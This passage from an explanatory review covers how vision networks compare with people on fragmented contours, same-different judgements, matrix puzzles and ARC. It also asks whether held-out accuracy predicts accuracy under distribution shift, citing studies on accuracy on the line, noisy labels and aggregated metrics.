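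In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a much larger comparison, with 52 models, 17 shifted datasets and 85,120 trials from 90 people. By then some networks had learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. According to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025), the models trained on the most data made the most human-like errors in that comparison, while those trained on less data made more idiosyncratic ones.

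### Objects in fragments

Lonnqvist and colleagues tested a much larger set of models on a single visual ability, joining pieces of an outline into a continuous contour. This ability lets people recognise a pan from a drawing in which most of the outline is missing. The researchers replaced the contours in pictures of everyday objects from 12 categories with fragments. In one series the fragments were short line segments that followed the direction of the contour, and in the other they were dots, which have no direction. Each series had nine levels, from the largest number of fragments that fit along the contour without overlapping down to 12% of that number.

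Fifty people did the task, half with segments and half with dots, and saw each picture for a fifth of a second. In the first test of the models, some models had to answer with the labels they were trained on, which the researchers mapped to the 12 categories. In the second, the researchers trained a decoder for each model on 120 other fragmented pictures per condition. The second test is easier and no longer a pure shifted test, because the decoder was trained on fragments.

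People and most models did almost perfectly on colour pictures and complete contours. The researchers fitted a rising logarithmic curve to accuracy on the fragmented pictures. For people, the curve is 0.29 ln(x) − 0.51, where x is the percentage of fragments shown. The table gives the values of this curve and of the corresponding curves for 528 publicly available models. Guessing would give 8% accuracy.

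| Fragments shown | People | Models with a trained decoder | Models using their own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

With very few fragments, people do no better than the models with decoders, but they gain more from additional fragments. Going from 12% to 100% of the fragments raises accuracy by about 60 percentage points for people but only about 20 for the models with decoders. Models that use their own labels barely improve, even though the fragments at the highest level trace the whole contour with small gaps.

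Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-4o, without any training on fragments, was almost as accurate as people. To investigate the differences, the researchers added several hundred networks of their own, for a total of 1,038. Accuracy on fragments correlated strongly with the number of training images (r = 0.81) and much less with the amount of computation per image (r = 0.33). Architecture mattered little on average. Models began to approach human accuracy only after training on about five billion images.

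Accuracy alone doesn't show that a model joins fragments together, because it might recognise an object from the positions of the fragments. Comparing segments with dots helps separate these possibilities, since both mark places along the contour but only segments show which way it continues. People were more accurate with segments, and so were the models on average. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias. It was larger in models trained on more data, and models with a larger bias were more accurate and more robust to other changes in the images. However, segments look more like pieces of drawn lines than dots do, so part of the advantage could come from familiarity.

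The researchers suggest that people, too, may learn to integrate contours from experience. The correlation with dataset size fits this idea but can't establish it. A collection of billions of web images probably contains many more sketches, stencils and dotted drawings than ImageNet does, so models trained on it may have had more practice with similar pictures. When the researchers trained models directly on contour integration, the models developed an integration bias and a higher shape bias than models trained specifically to use shape. This is better evidence of a causal link between joining contours and choosing shape over texture, because the researchers changed the training themselves instead of comparing models that already differed in many ways.

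## Same-different judgements and visual reasoning

A network can recognise a pan from its appearance alone. Other visual questions concern a relation between objects, and the simplest is whether two shapes are the same. Recognising either shape doesn't help, because any shape can appear in a matching or a mismatched pair. The task suits shifted tests because a designer can replace all the shapes with new kinds without changing the rule for a correct answer.

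### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems. The images are 128 by 128 pixels and show randomly generated closed outlines. In each problem, a rule about the arrangement of the shapes divides the images into two categories:

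- **Problem 1:** the two shapes are identical except for their position, or they are different.
- **Problem 4:** the small shape is inside the large one, or outside it.
- **Problem 9:** the largest of three shapes lies between the other two, or it doesn't.
- **Problem 21:** one shape is a moved, resized and rotated copy of the other, or it isn't.

Twenty people tried to learn the rules by trial and error. They sorted one image at a time, without time pressure, and every earlier image stayed on the screen in its correct category. The researchers counted a rule as learned after seven correct answers in a row, and an attempt as failed if this did not happen within 35 images. People learned the rule in 397 of 460 attempts, after seeing 6.27 images on average. On problem 1, 19 of the 20 succeeded, after an average of 3.26 images.

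The researchers also tested boosting, a method that combines many simple yes-or-no tests on measurements of the image. With ten training examples per category, it was at chance on nearly every problem. With 10,000 examples and the richest set of measurements, its error rate was below 10% on 11 problems and between 10% and 25% on another five.

On problem 1, the result depended heavily on the measurements. The error rate was 42.7% when the program could only count black pixels in rectangles, 12.6% when it also had statistics about edges, and 1.6% when it had the image's Fourier spectrum as well. The Fourier spectrum gives the strength of each regular wave pattern that makes up an image. If an image contains two copies of a shape separated by a displacement d, the strength of wave k is

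|F(k)|² × 2(1 + cos(k·d)),

where F is the spectrum of one copy. The second factor falls to zero at regular intervals whatever the shape is, so the spectrum has dark stripes. Two different shapes generally leave no such stripes. This probably explains much of the improvement, since Fleuret and colleagues report that the Fourier measurements exposed symmetries in this problem. On problem 21, where the copy is also rotated and resized, the same program stayed at chance.

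A program from 2011 could already correctly classify more than 98% of held-out images from problem 1 without anything like a general concept of sameness. Other problems had simpler cues. In problem 8, one category has a small shape inside a large one, and the other has the two shapes apart. The researchers had equalised the average number of black pixels between categories, but the pixels are more spread out when the shapes are apart, so a threshold on that spread alone gives an error rate of only 9%.

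### Why a fixed template cannot answer the question

A template is a set of weights, one for each pixel, that turns an image into a single score. Suppose an image has one shape on the left and one on the right, and each can be either A or B. Let l(A) be what shape A adds to the score when it is on the left, and r(A) what it adds on the right. To answer correctly, the template must give matching pairs a score above some threshold c and mismatched pairs a score below it:

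- l(A) + r(A) > c and l(B) + r(B) > c
- l(A) + r(B) < c and l(B) + r(A) < c

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives a total above 2c, and adding those in the second gives a total below 2c. But both totals consist of the same four terms, so no choice of weights can work, even with only two shapes in two fixed positions. Reversing the roles of high and low scores leads to the same contradiction.

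A network with several layers can avoid the problem by comparing regions. One of its filters can have positive weights in one region and matching negative weights in another, so that identical shapes cancel out. A later layer can then check whether the outputs of a group of these filters are all near zero. Such a subtraction template works for any shape, but only when the two shapes are separated by the displacement it was built for, so a network needs a separate template for each displacement to handle every arrangement this way.

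### Small convolutional networks

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine small convolutional networks on each SVRT problem and recorded the best score. The networks did worse on every problem about sameness than on the problems about spatial relations. In problem 20, the task is to judge whether one shape is the mirror image of the other. People who learned the rule needed about six examples, but the best network was still close to chance after a million examples.

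SVRT problems also differ in the number of shapes and how they are arranged, so these differences, rather than the rule, might have made some of them hard. The researchers therefore made a new set in which every image could be used for either kind of problem. Each image contained two or more small square patterns of black and white pixels. The network had to determine whether the patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically for the spatial problem, and whether at least two were identical for the same-different problem.

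They trained one network design ten times for each setting, using 20 million images each time. On the spatial problem, every run quickly approached 100% accuracy. On the same-different problem, more than half of the runs never rose above chance when the images were more than 60 pixels wide. Among the runs that did learn, accuracy fell as the images got larger or contained more patterns. Wider and deeper versions of the network were more accurate when they learned, but they more often failed to learn.

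Enlarging the patterns from 3 to 7 pixels a side had no significant effect, although it raised the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion. A network that memorised patterns would have had far more to memorise. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned subtraction templates, which work for any pattern but only for particular arrangements of the patterns. Two 4-by-4 patterns can be displaced from each other in about 6,400 ways in an image 60 pixels wide and about 62,000 ways in one 180 pixels wide, so larger images should make this method much harder to learn.

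The explanation fits the effects of pattern size and image size. It fits the effect of the number of patterns less well, because a template that finds one matching pair should still work when the image contains other patterns. The researchers also inferred the templates from how learning went, without examining the networks' filters.

In other work, they found that networks learned easily when each item had its own input channel. They concluded that feedback mechanisms such as attention and perceptual grouping are probably important for recognising relations. They also noted that newborn ducklings can learn the concept of sameness from a single example. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components* independently confirmed that convolutional networks learn spatial relations more easily than sameness. It also found that people's brain activity differs between the two kinds of task,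 and it attributes the difference to recurrent mechanisms such as working memory.

### Deeper networks on the same images

Funke and colleagues objected that the earlier networks were much smaller than those normally used for object recognition. They used a ResNet-50, as in their closed-contour experiment. This one had already been trained on ImageNet, and they trained it further on each SVRT problem separately. With 28,000 training images, it scored above 90% on held-out images of all 23 problems.

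Nicola Messina and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that ResNets and two other recent kinds of network could learn the same-different problems, while the older AlexNet and VGG had difficulty. According to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, ResNets score above 99% on problem 1, while AlexNet performs at chance.

These results refute the claim that feedforward networks cannot learn to classify SVRT images as same or different. They also weaken the argument for feedback. An attention mechanism helped the small networks, but this shows only that attention is one way to solve the problem. The distinction between feedforward and recurrent networks is also not sharp, since a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a feedforward network with more layers.

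The same-different problems were still harder to learn. Accuracy fell more on these problems than on the spatial ones when Funke and colleagues used only 1,000 training images, and also when they started from random parameters instead of a network trained on ImageNet. They warn against comparing this with how quickly people learn, because people already have a lifetime of visual experience.

The high scores don't show whether ResNet-50 had learned a general rule. A larger network may just store more templates, which would fit the earlier finding that larger networks did better on these problems. The same program generated the training and test shapes, and Funke and colleagues noted that their results might not hold for other visual reasoning datasets.

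### The same relation with new shapes

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) made nine new sets of images that follow the rule of problem 1. They trained ResNet-50 only on the original problem, tested it on all ten sets, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. A badly placed decision threshold can't lower the AUC.

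| AUC of ResNet-50 | Test images |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | New images from the original program |
| 0.8 or higher | Irregular polygons; regular polygons; polygons with a gap |
| Between 0.7 and 0.8 | Polygons with thicker lines; regular polygons, where the "different" shape is a cut-up version of the other |
| 0.7 or lower | Polygons in a random colour; filled polygons; bent lines; arrows |

The network did well only when the new shapes looked like those it was trained on. It did well on irregular polygons drawn as thin black outlines, but poorly when the researchers changed only their colour or filled them in. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern. So did a relation network, which compares every pair of positions in an image and was designed for questions about relations, although it did better on thick lines and filled shapes.

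These tests show that the networks had not learned sameness as a general relation. Of the nine sets, those that vary colour or filling change only the appearance of the shapes, while the bent-line and arrow sets also change how much a mismatched pair differs. In the original problem, "different" meant two unrelated random shapes. In a mismatched bent-line pair, the second line is the same except that its two halves join on opposite sides, and in a mismatched arrow pair, the heads point the other way. A network that had learned to answer "same" for roughly similar shapes would be right on the original images and wrong on many of the bent-line and arrow images.

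Further experiments help to separate the two difficulties. The researchers trained networks on two tasks. One was to judge sameness, using only the original images, and the other was to judge whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one, using images from all ten sets. The networks did almost perfectly on the position task, so they could process the new shapes. After this training, ResNet-50's AUC on the same-different task was above 0.7 on every set except the bent lines and arrows. It therefore seems to have struggled with coloured and filled shapes partly because it had never seen such shapes.

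More variety in training helped, but not on every test set. In another experiment, the networks learned both tasks on all ten sets and were then tested on four new ones. They again judged position almost perfectly, but their AUC for sameness was between 0.7 and 0.8 on rectangles and no higher than 0.7 on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. On the last three, the networks tended to classify different shapes as the same. The mismatched pairs were again close to identical. For example, two rectangles could differ by as little as 4 pixels in width or height, and the connected circles differed only in whether the larger one was at the top or the bottom.

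Too much tolerance for small differences can't be the whole explanation, because the training images for this experiment included the bent lines and arrows. The connected squares were the bent lines with one extra horizontal line, yet this change lowered performance sharply. The study used only simulations, so it has no human baseline. People can presumably tell an arrow from its reverse, but it is less clear how often they would miss a 4-pixel difference, especially in a brief glimpse.

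Networks that received each shape in a separate image did not have to find the shapes before comparing them, but they also did poorly on bent lines when trained only on irregular polygons. Puebla and Bowers concluded that same-different relations were beyond the convolutional networks of the time, and that some form of symbolic processing might be necessary.

### Attempts at a general solution

One response was to design networks that represent objects separately. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) tested five such designs alongside ResNet-50. One assigns parts of the image to competing "slots", one for each object. Others direct attention to one part after another or store descriptions of objects in a memory. The researchers trained the networks on problem 1, aiming for about 99% accuracy, then tested them on the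 original images and the 13 other sets from their earlier study.

Three of the designs tended to do better than ResNet-50 on the sets where ResNet-50 did worst, but none did well on all of them. A fourth, the emergent symbol binding network, stayed at chance even on problem 1, although its inventors had reported that it could judge completely new objects. Further analysis showed that it could learn the task only when it received the objects one at a time, each centred in its image. Its earlier success had depended on this condition, which the inventors' test never varied.

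#### Networks pretrained on images and captions

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, obtained much better results without a special design. They started with networks that had already learned to match images with captions by a method called CLIP, and trained them further on one of four kinds of object:

- random outlines like those in SVRT
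- handwritten characters
- shapes with colours and textures
- photographs of objects

Each image showed two objects on a white background, which counted as the same only if every pixel matched. The table gives the median accuracy of a vision transformer over five training runs. Italics mark the figures for held-out objects of the familiar kind.

| Trained on | Outlines | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
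|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | *99.6%* | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | *99.4%* | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | *100%* | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | *100%* |

All four networks scored above 99% on familiar kinds of object, but only the one trained on outlines did well on everything. The network trained on photographs was perfect on new photographs and at chance on outlines. The researchers found that vision transformers generally compare colour or texture, and learn to compare shape only when the training images lack the other two. Black outlines on white all have the same colour, so a network that compared only colours would label every pair "same" and score 50%. Badly placed thresholds explain only some of the low scores.

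The network trained on outlines also reached up to 90% accuracy on realistic images of three-dimensional objects, without further training on them. This is strong evidence against the view that standard networks can learn sameness only for shapes that look like their training data. But one of the network's five training runs did much worse than the others on new kinds of object, and the median does not show this.

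Pretraining mattered a great deal, since without it a vision transformer performed at chance even on held-out outlines. The transformer design may also have helped, because it relates distant patches directly. After training on outlines, a ResNet-50 with the same kind of pretraining averaged 83.9% on new kinds of object, compared with 97.8% for the pretrained transformer.

This test changed the appearance of the objects completely but kept the layout and the white background. Mismatched coloured shapes differed in shape, colour and texture at once. The four sets did not include pairs designed to be nearly identical, like the arrows the earlier networks failed on. The results therefore show that the transformer's rule carried over to new kinds of object, but they give less evidence about how well it detected small differences.

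#### Learning to learn from a few examples

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to small convolutional networks and changed only the training procedure. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters so that it would do better on the examples it has just seen. Meta-learning adjusts them so that the network would do better on new examples after a little practice. If θ stands for the current parameters and Lₜ for the loss on shape set t, the procedure minimises the sum over all sets of

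Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)).

The expression in brackets is the network after one practice step, and α sets the size of that step. In each round, the network practised on 4 to 10 labelled images from one shape set, and the procedure then tested it on three other images from the same set. A rule tied to the details of the practice images would not help with the other three, so this procedure should favour a more general rule.

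Networks with two, four or six convolutional layers, trained in the ordinary way on all ten shape sets from 2022, averaged close to 50% accuracy even on familiar kinds of shape. After meta-learning on the same images, the six-layer network was almost perfect on those shapes. The researchers then left one shape set at a time out of training and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten sets and lower for arrows, bent lines and cut-up polygons. Bent lines were the hardest, but accuracy on them was still above chance.

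The result shows that an architecture's failure under one training procedure is poor evidence that it can't learn a relation. But the test is easier than the one in which ResNet-50 learned from a single set. This network had trained on nine kinds of shape, and it practises on a few labelled images before it answers. If those images come from the new set, they help it adapt to the shift. Mismatched pairs are closely related in the three sets with lower accuracy, so the network still had the most trouble with fine comparisons.

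### Matrix puzzles

Matrix puzzles, used in intelligence tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, combine several relations, whereas same-different tests use one at a time. The solver sees a 3-by-3 grid of pictures with the last one missing and must choose the picture that completes the pattern, usually from eight options. In each row, for example, the number of shapes may grow by one from one picture to the next while their colour stays the same.

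In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) designed several kinds of shift between training and test puzzles. A program generated the puzzles from explicit rules, so they could choose exactly which rules and values to leave out of training. In the neutral version, training and test puzzles came from the same distribution, and the best network scored about 63%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In the interpolation version, the shades and sizes in the test puzzles lay between those used in training, and the network scored about 64%. In the extrapolation version, the test shades and sizes lay beyond the training range, and the score fell to about 17%.

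The network performed far better on values inside the training range than on values outside it, although both versions of the test used the same rules and none of the test values had appeared in training. A score from only one version would have overstated or understated how well the network generalizes.

The answer choices can also give a puzzle away. In RAVEN, a widely used set from 2019, the program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is a large grey pentagon. The eight options might then be:

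| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | large | grey |
| 2 | pentagon | small | grey |
| 3 | pentagon | large | black |
| 4 | pentagon | large | grey |
| 5 | circle | large | grey |
| 6 | pentagon | medium | grey |
| 7 | pentagon | large | white |
| 8 | hexagon | large | grey |

Five options are pentagons, six are large and six are grey. Only option 4, the correct answer, combines the most common shape, size and colour, so a solver can find it without looking at the grid.

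*Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) showed that networks could use this flaw. A network given only the answer choices scored more than 90%. Accuracy on held-out puzzles couldn't reveal the problem because the same program had generated their answer choices. Removing the grid revealed it because the intended rules couldn't solve the puzzles without the grid.

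Designers can fix this by balancing the options. If they use two shapes, two sizes and two shades and include all eight combinations, each shape, size and shade appears equally often, in four options. Hu and colleagues generated new options on a similar principle, and the accuracy of networks that saw only the options then fell to roughly the level of guessing.

*Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* argues that every dataset then used to test relational reasoning, including RAVEN, had some shortcoming.

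### Rule discovery in 2026

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) changes the rule from task to task to make fixed rules less useful. Each task has a few pairs of small coloured grids, and in each pair one grid is a transformed version of the other. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule may be to delete every object except the largest.

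Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, rose from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for the same company's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The low scores of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. However, the gain is not direct evidence about vision, because ARC Prize's standard test gives the grids to models as rows of numbers. It also doesn't show whether convolutional networks can learn sameness from images, since the models tested are different systems with a different kind of input.

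A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. If the largest object is always the only red one, "keep the red object" produces the same grid as "keep the largest object".

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models for their rules as well as their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler tasks built around basic concepts such as inside and outside. When the grids were presented as text, some models matched human accuracy. But even the best models often relied on surface features, and their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did.

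When the same models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply. Many of their stated rules still matched the intended ones, but the models often failed to apply them correctly. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overstate the models' grasp of the rules with text and understate it with images. A stated rule isn't conclusive evidence of how a model works either, because the model may describe one rule and produce its answer another way. The models were from 2025, and higher accuracy in 2026 doesn't by itself show that newer ones use the intended rules more often.

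## Whether held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Networks with near-perfect held-out accuracy have failed on white lines, unfamiliar curves and new kinds of shape. Yet when researchers test many models on the same held-out set and the same shifted set, the models with higher held-out accuracy usually also do better on the shifted images. This pattern is the strongest empirical argument for trusting held-out accuracy. If it were reliable, a developer could pick the best model for a new setting without labelling any images from that setting.

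### Accuracy on the line

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, called ImageNetV2. According to *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), Recht's team tried to repeat the original collection process as closely as possible, and the new set has three versions of 10,000 images each. Networks scored lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed.

John Miller and colleagues studied the pattern across many more shifts in 2021 and named it "accuracy on the line". *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes the relation Miller's team found as almost perfectly linear. It holds for ImageNetV2, for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set called CIFAR-10.1, and for more complex collections such as WILDS, which includes satellite images from new regions and tissue images from new hospitals. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which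 aren't neural networks, also follow a linear trend (Şimşek, Hall and Sagun, 2022, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*).

The line is straight only on a particular scale. If H is a model's held-out accuracy and S its accuracy on the shifted set, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(S) = a Φ⁻¹(H) + b.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below z. Its inverse, the probit, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The probit scale stretches the range near 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% covers about the same distance as one from 50% to 60%. Each model is one point on the graph, and researchers choose a and b to fit the points.

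Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced a measure called effective robustness in 2020. It is the amount by which a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what the line predicts from its held-out accuracy. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is −0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Its probit | 0.842 | 0.674 |
| Probit of shifted accuracy, from the line | 0.257 | 0.107 |
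| Shifted accuracy, from the line | 60.2% | 54.3% |
| Measured shifted accuracy | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Effective robustness, in points | −0.2 | +4.7 |

Model A is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but model B is more robust in the sense that it does much better on them than other models with the same held-out accuracy. The drop in accuracy would be a misleading measure of robustness. A model on the line with 95% held-out accuracy would score 83.7% on the shifted set, a drop of about 11 points compared with model A's 20, although neither model is unusually robust.

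### Ranking, size of the drop and choice of rule

A developer can't calculate the drop in accuracy from held-out accuracy alone, even when the line fits perfectly, because a and b differ between shifts and fitting them takes labelled images from the shifted source. For example, Şimşek and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 that scored 83% on held-out images, 71% on CIFAR-10.1, 69% on a harder rebuilt set and 57% on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures.

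A correct ranking also doesn't show which rule the networks use. In the cow-and-camel example, 95% of the held-out animals stand on their usual ground, but only half of those in the balanced set do. Suppose two networks both rely on the background, and each is 30 percentage points less accurate for animals on unusual ground. Both then score 13.5 points lower on the balanced set than on the held-out set, so held-out accuracy ranks them correctly even though both rely on the background.

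| | Usual ground | Unusual ground | Held-out set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker network | 90% | 60% | 88.5% | 75% |
| Stronger network | 96% | 66% | 94.5% | 81% |

Held-out accuracy ranks the two networks correctly. A hundred networks of this kind would all lie on one straight line, 13.5 points below the line where held-out and shifted accuracy are equal, and all would depend on the background. Models can therefore fall on a straight line even when they all share a shortcut.

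Ranking models by held-out accuracy also helps little when underspecification leaves them with nearly equal accuracy, as with the 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed.

### Why the ranking usually survives

A shifted set may contain much the same kinds of image as the held-out set, but with a larger share of difficult ones. Şimşek and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how much a group of networks disagreed about each image. They averaged the networks' probabilities for each class and calculated the entropy of these averages, −Σ p ln p. The entropy is zero when every network is certain of the same class and about 2.3 when the average is spread evenly over ten classes. They then averaged each image's entropy over training to get its "confusion score".

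The mean score was 0.36 on the held-out images and between 0.54 and 0.64 on the three shifted sets. Most of the drop in accuracy came from images with high scores. If one network is more accurate than another on both clear and confusing images, it will be more accurate on any mixture of the two, so a larger share of confusing images lowers both networks' accuracy without changing their ranking.

The confusion scores also let the researchers estimate a network's accuracy on shifted images without labels for them. Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of clear images and 50% of confusing ones. If 80% of the held-out images are clear, its held-out accuracy is 86%. If only half of the shifted images are clear, we would expect its accuracy on them to be 72.5%. This estimate assumes that the network does equally well on clear images from both sources, but a shortcut can make that assumption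 false. The researchers found planes photographed over the sea that had low confusion scores because the networks gave them the same wrong label, "ship". For a shifted set full of such planes, the estimated accuracy would be high even though the actual accuracy was very low.

### Curved relations

The ranking of two models can change under shift when one is better on common images but worse on rare ones. Suppose 90% of the held-out images belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority, while the shifted set has equal numbers of both. If one model is g points more accurate than the other on the majority but l points less accurate on the minority, its held-out accuracy is higher when l is less than 9g, and its shifted accuracy is lower when l is more than g. With a gain of 2 points and a loss of 10, its held-out accuracy is 0.8 points higher and its shifted accuracy is 4 points lower.

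Liang and colleagues used these proportions to look for such trade-offs in trained networks. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, the length of training and other settings. In three datasets, the label was correlated with an irrelevant feature; for example, cats mostly appeared indoors and dogs outdoors. In the other three, the minority group was rare without such a correlation.

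When the researchers plotted accuracy on the minority against accuracy on the majority, the models fell along a curve instead of a straight line. The curve bent more in the datasets with a misleading feature, and in controlled experiments, strengthening that feature's correlation with the label bent it further. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

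Models need not fall on the curve. If a coin flip decides which of two models classifies each image, the pair's average accuracy falls on the straight line between the two models' points. Liang and colleagues still present their finding as an extension of accuracy on the line, because the relation was precise. Someone who knew the curve could use it to predict shifted accuracy, but a straight line fitted to the weaker models would give wrong predictions for the stronger ones.

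### Noisy labels and negative relations

Higher held-out accuracy can go with lower accuracy under shift when networks memorise wrong labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this first on coloured handwritten digits, where networks had to tell whether each digit was below five. Colour partly predicted the label, but less well in the shifted test set. The researchers mislabelled some training images and trained each network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, networks with higher held-out accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy, but when more were wrong, they had lower shifted accuracy.

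They repeated the test with satellite images in which the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. They trained more than 400 convolutional networks and corrupted labels with a probability of 50%.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every label? | Relation between held-out and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No, because of early stopping, smaller networks or other limits | Positive, but weaker |

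The misleading link between region and object was present throughout, so it wasn't enough by itself to reverse the relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift. The relation reversed only when the networks had also completely fitted wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the misleading link was necessary for the reversal.

Their explanation is that memorising wrong labels makes a classifier sensitive to many features that have nothing to do with the task. They proved a result for linear classifiers, which takes a simple form if all the irrelevant features have equal influence. Suppose an image has a score of C on the correct side of zero, and the classifier gives each of m irrelevant features a weight of w. A shift moves each feature by ν on average in the harmful direction, with independent random variation of size σ. If mwν is greater than C, the probability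 of an error is at least

1 − exp(−(mwν − C)² / (2mw²σ²)).

With C = 1, w = 0.1, ν = 0.5 and σ = 1, this is 71% for 40 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100. The total harmful shift grows in proportion to m, the number of irrelevant features, while the random variation grows only with the square root of m.

More training data doesn't necessarily improve accuracy under shift. In simulations with linear classifiers, larger training sets always raised held-out accuracy, but they lowered accuracy on shifted data if some training labels were wrong. When a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger set gives the classifier more wrong labels to memorise.

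Corrupting labels half the time is extreme, so the satellite experiment shows that noise can reverse the relation but not how often this happens in practice. Sanyal and colleagues cite earlier studies by Florian Wenzel and colleagues and by Damien Teney and colleagues, which suggested that accuracy on the line holds for most datasets and training setups, but not all.

### Reversals hidden in an average

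A positive correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on a whole shifted test set can also hide a negative correlation on much of that set. Suppose model A scores 70% on three fifths of the shifted images and 90% on the rest, while model B scores 74% and 80%. Model A is ahead overall, 78% to 76.4%, but B is more accurate on the larger group. If A also has the higher held-out accuracy, the overall scores will seem to confirm that held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift.

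In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to search widely used shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy tend to have lower accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the shifted set.

The MIT LIDS news article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital. Their average performance at the second hospital was still high. A hospital choosing a model by average performance could therefore have picked one that did poorly on most of its patients.

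This kind of search has to rule out two simpler explanations for a reversal. Some images are hard for every model, and MIT IMES's version of the article reports that the researchers trained thousands of models and separated these images out. Some subsets could also show a reversal by chance, because the method looks for images that produce one. Salaudeen and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the images within each subset share recognisable content.

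Many researchers had taken the line as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, but Salaudeen and colleagues reply that it can result from averaging over different kinds of image. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* also argues that the test sets are at fault, because they don't change the correlations that harmful shortcuts depend on. In a related theoretical paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and others found that the strong positive relation is absent when such correlations reverse between training and test.

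This criticism is sound if the purpose of a test set is to expose shortcuts, but it is weaker as a claim about practice. Data from a collection of hospitals or camera locations may show a straight-line relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy, because shifts between such places often leave the main correlations intact. The line is then useful for predicting accuracy at those places, but it may not hold at a place where the correlations reverse.

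### Estimates from unlabelled shifted images

Developers often have images from a new setting but no labels for them. A common way to estimate accuracy on these images, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses a network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Suppose a network is right on 90% of held-out images. The developer finds the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of those images, then counts how often its confidence exceeds the same threshold on the shifted images. If it does on 70% of them, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Another method measures how often different models agree on the shifted images, since agreement on held-out and shifted images tends to follow a line much like the one for accuracy.

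Yu and colleagues compared ten such methods on 29 shifted test sets, 27 of them made of images, using 1,444 trained models. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method puts the models in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. They counted a method as effective on a test set if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Shifted test set | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
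|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++, objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Camera traps at new locations | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, water birds shown on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

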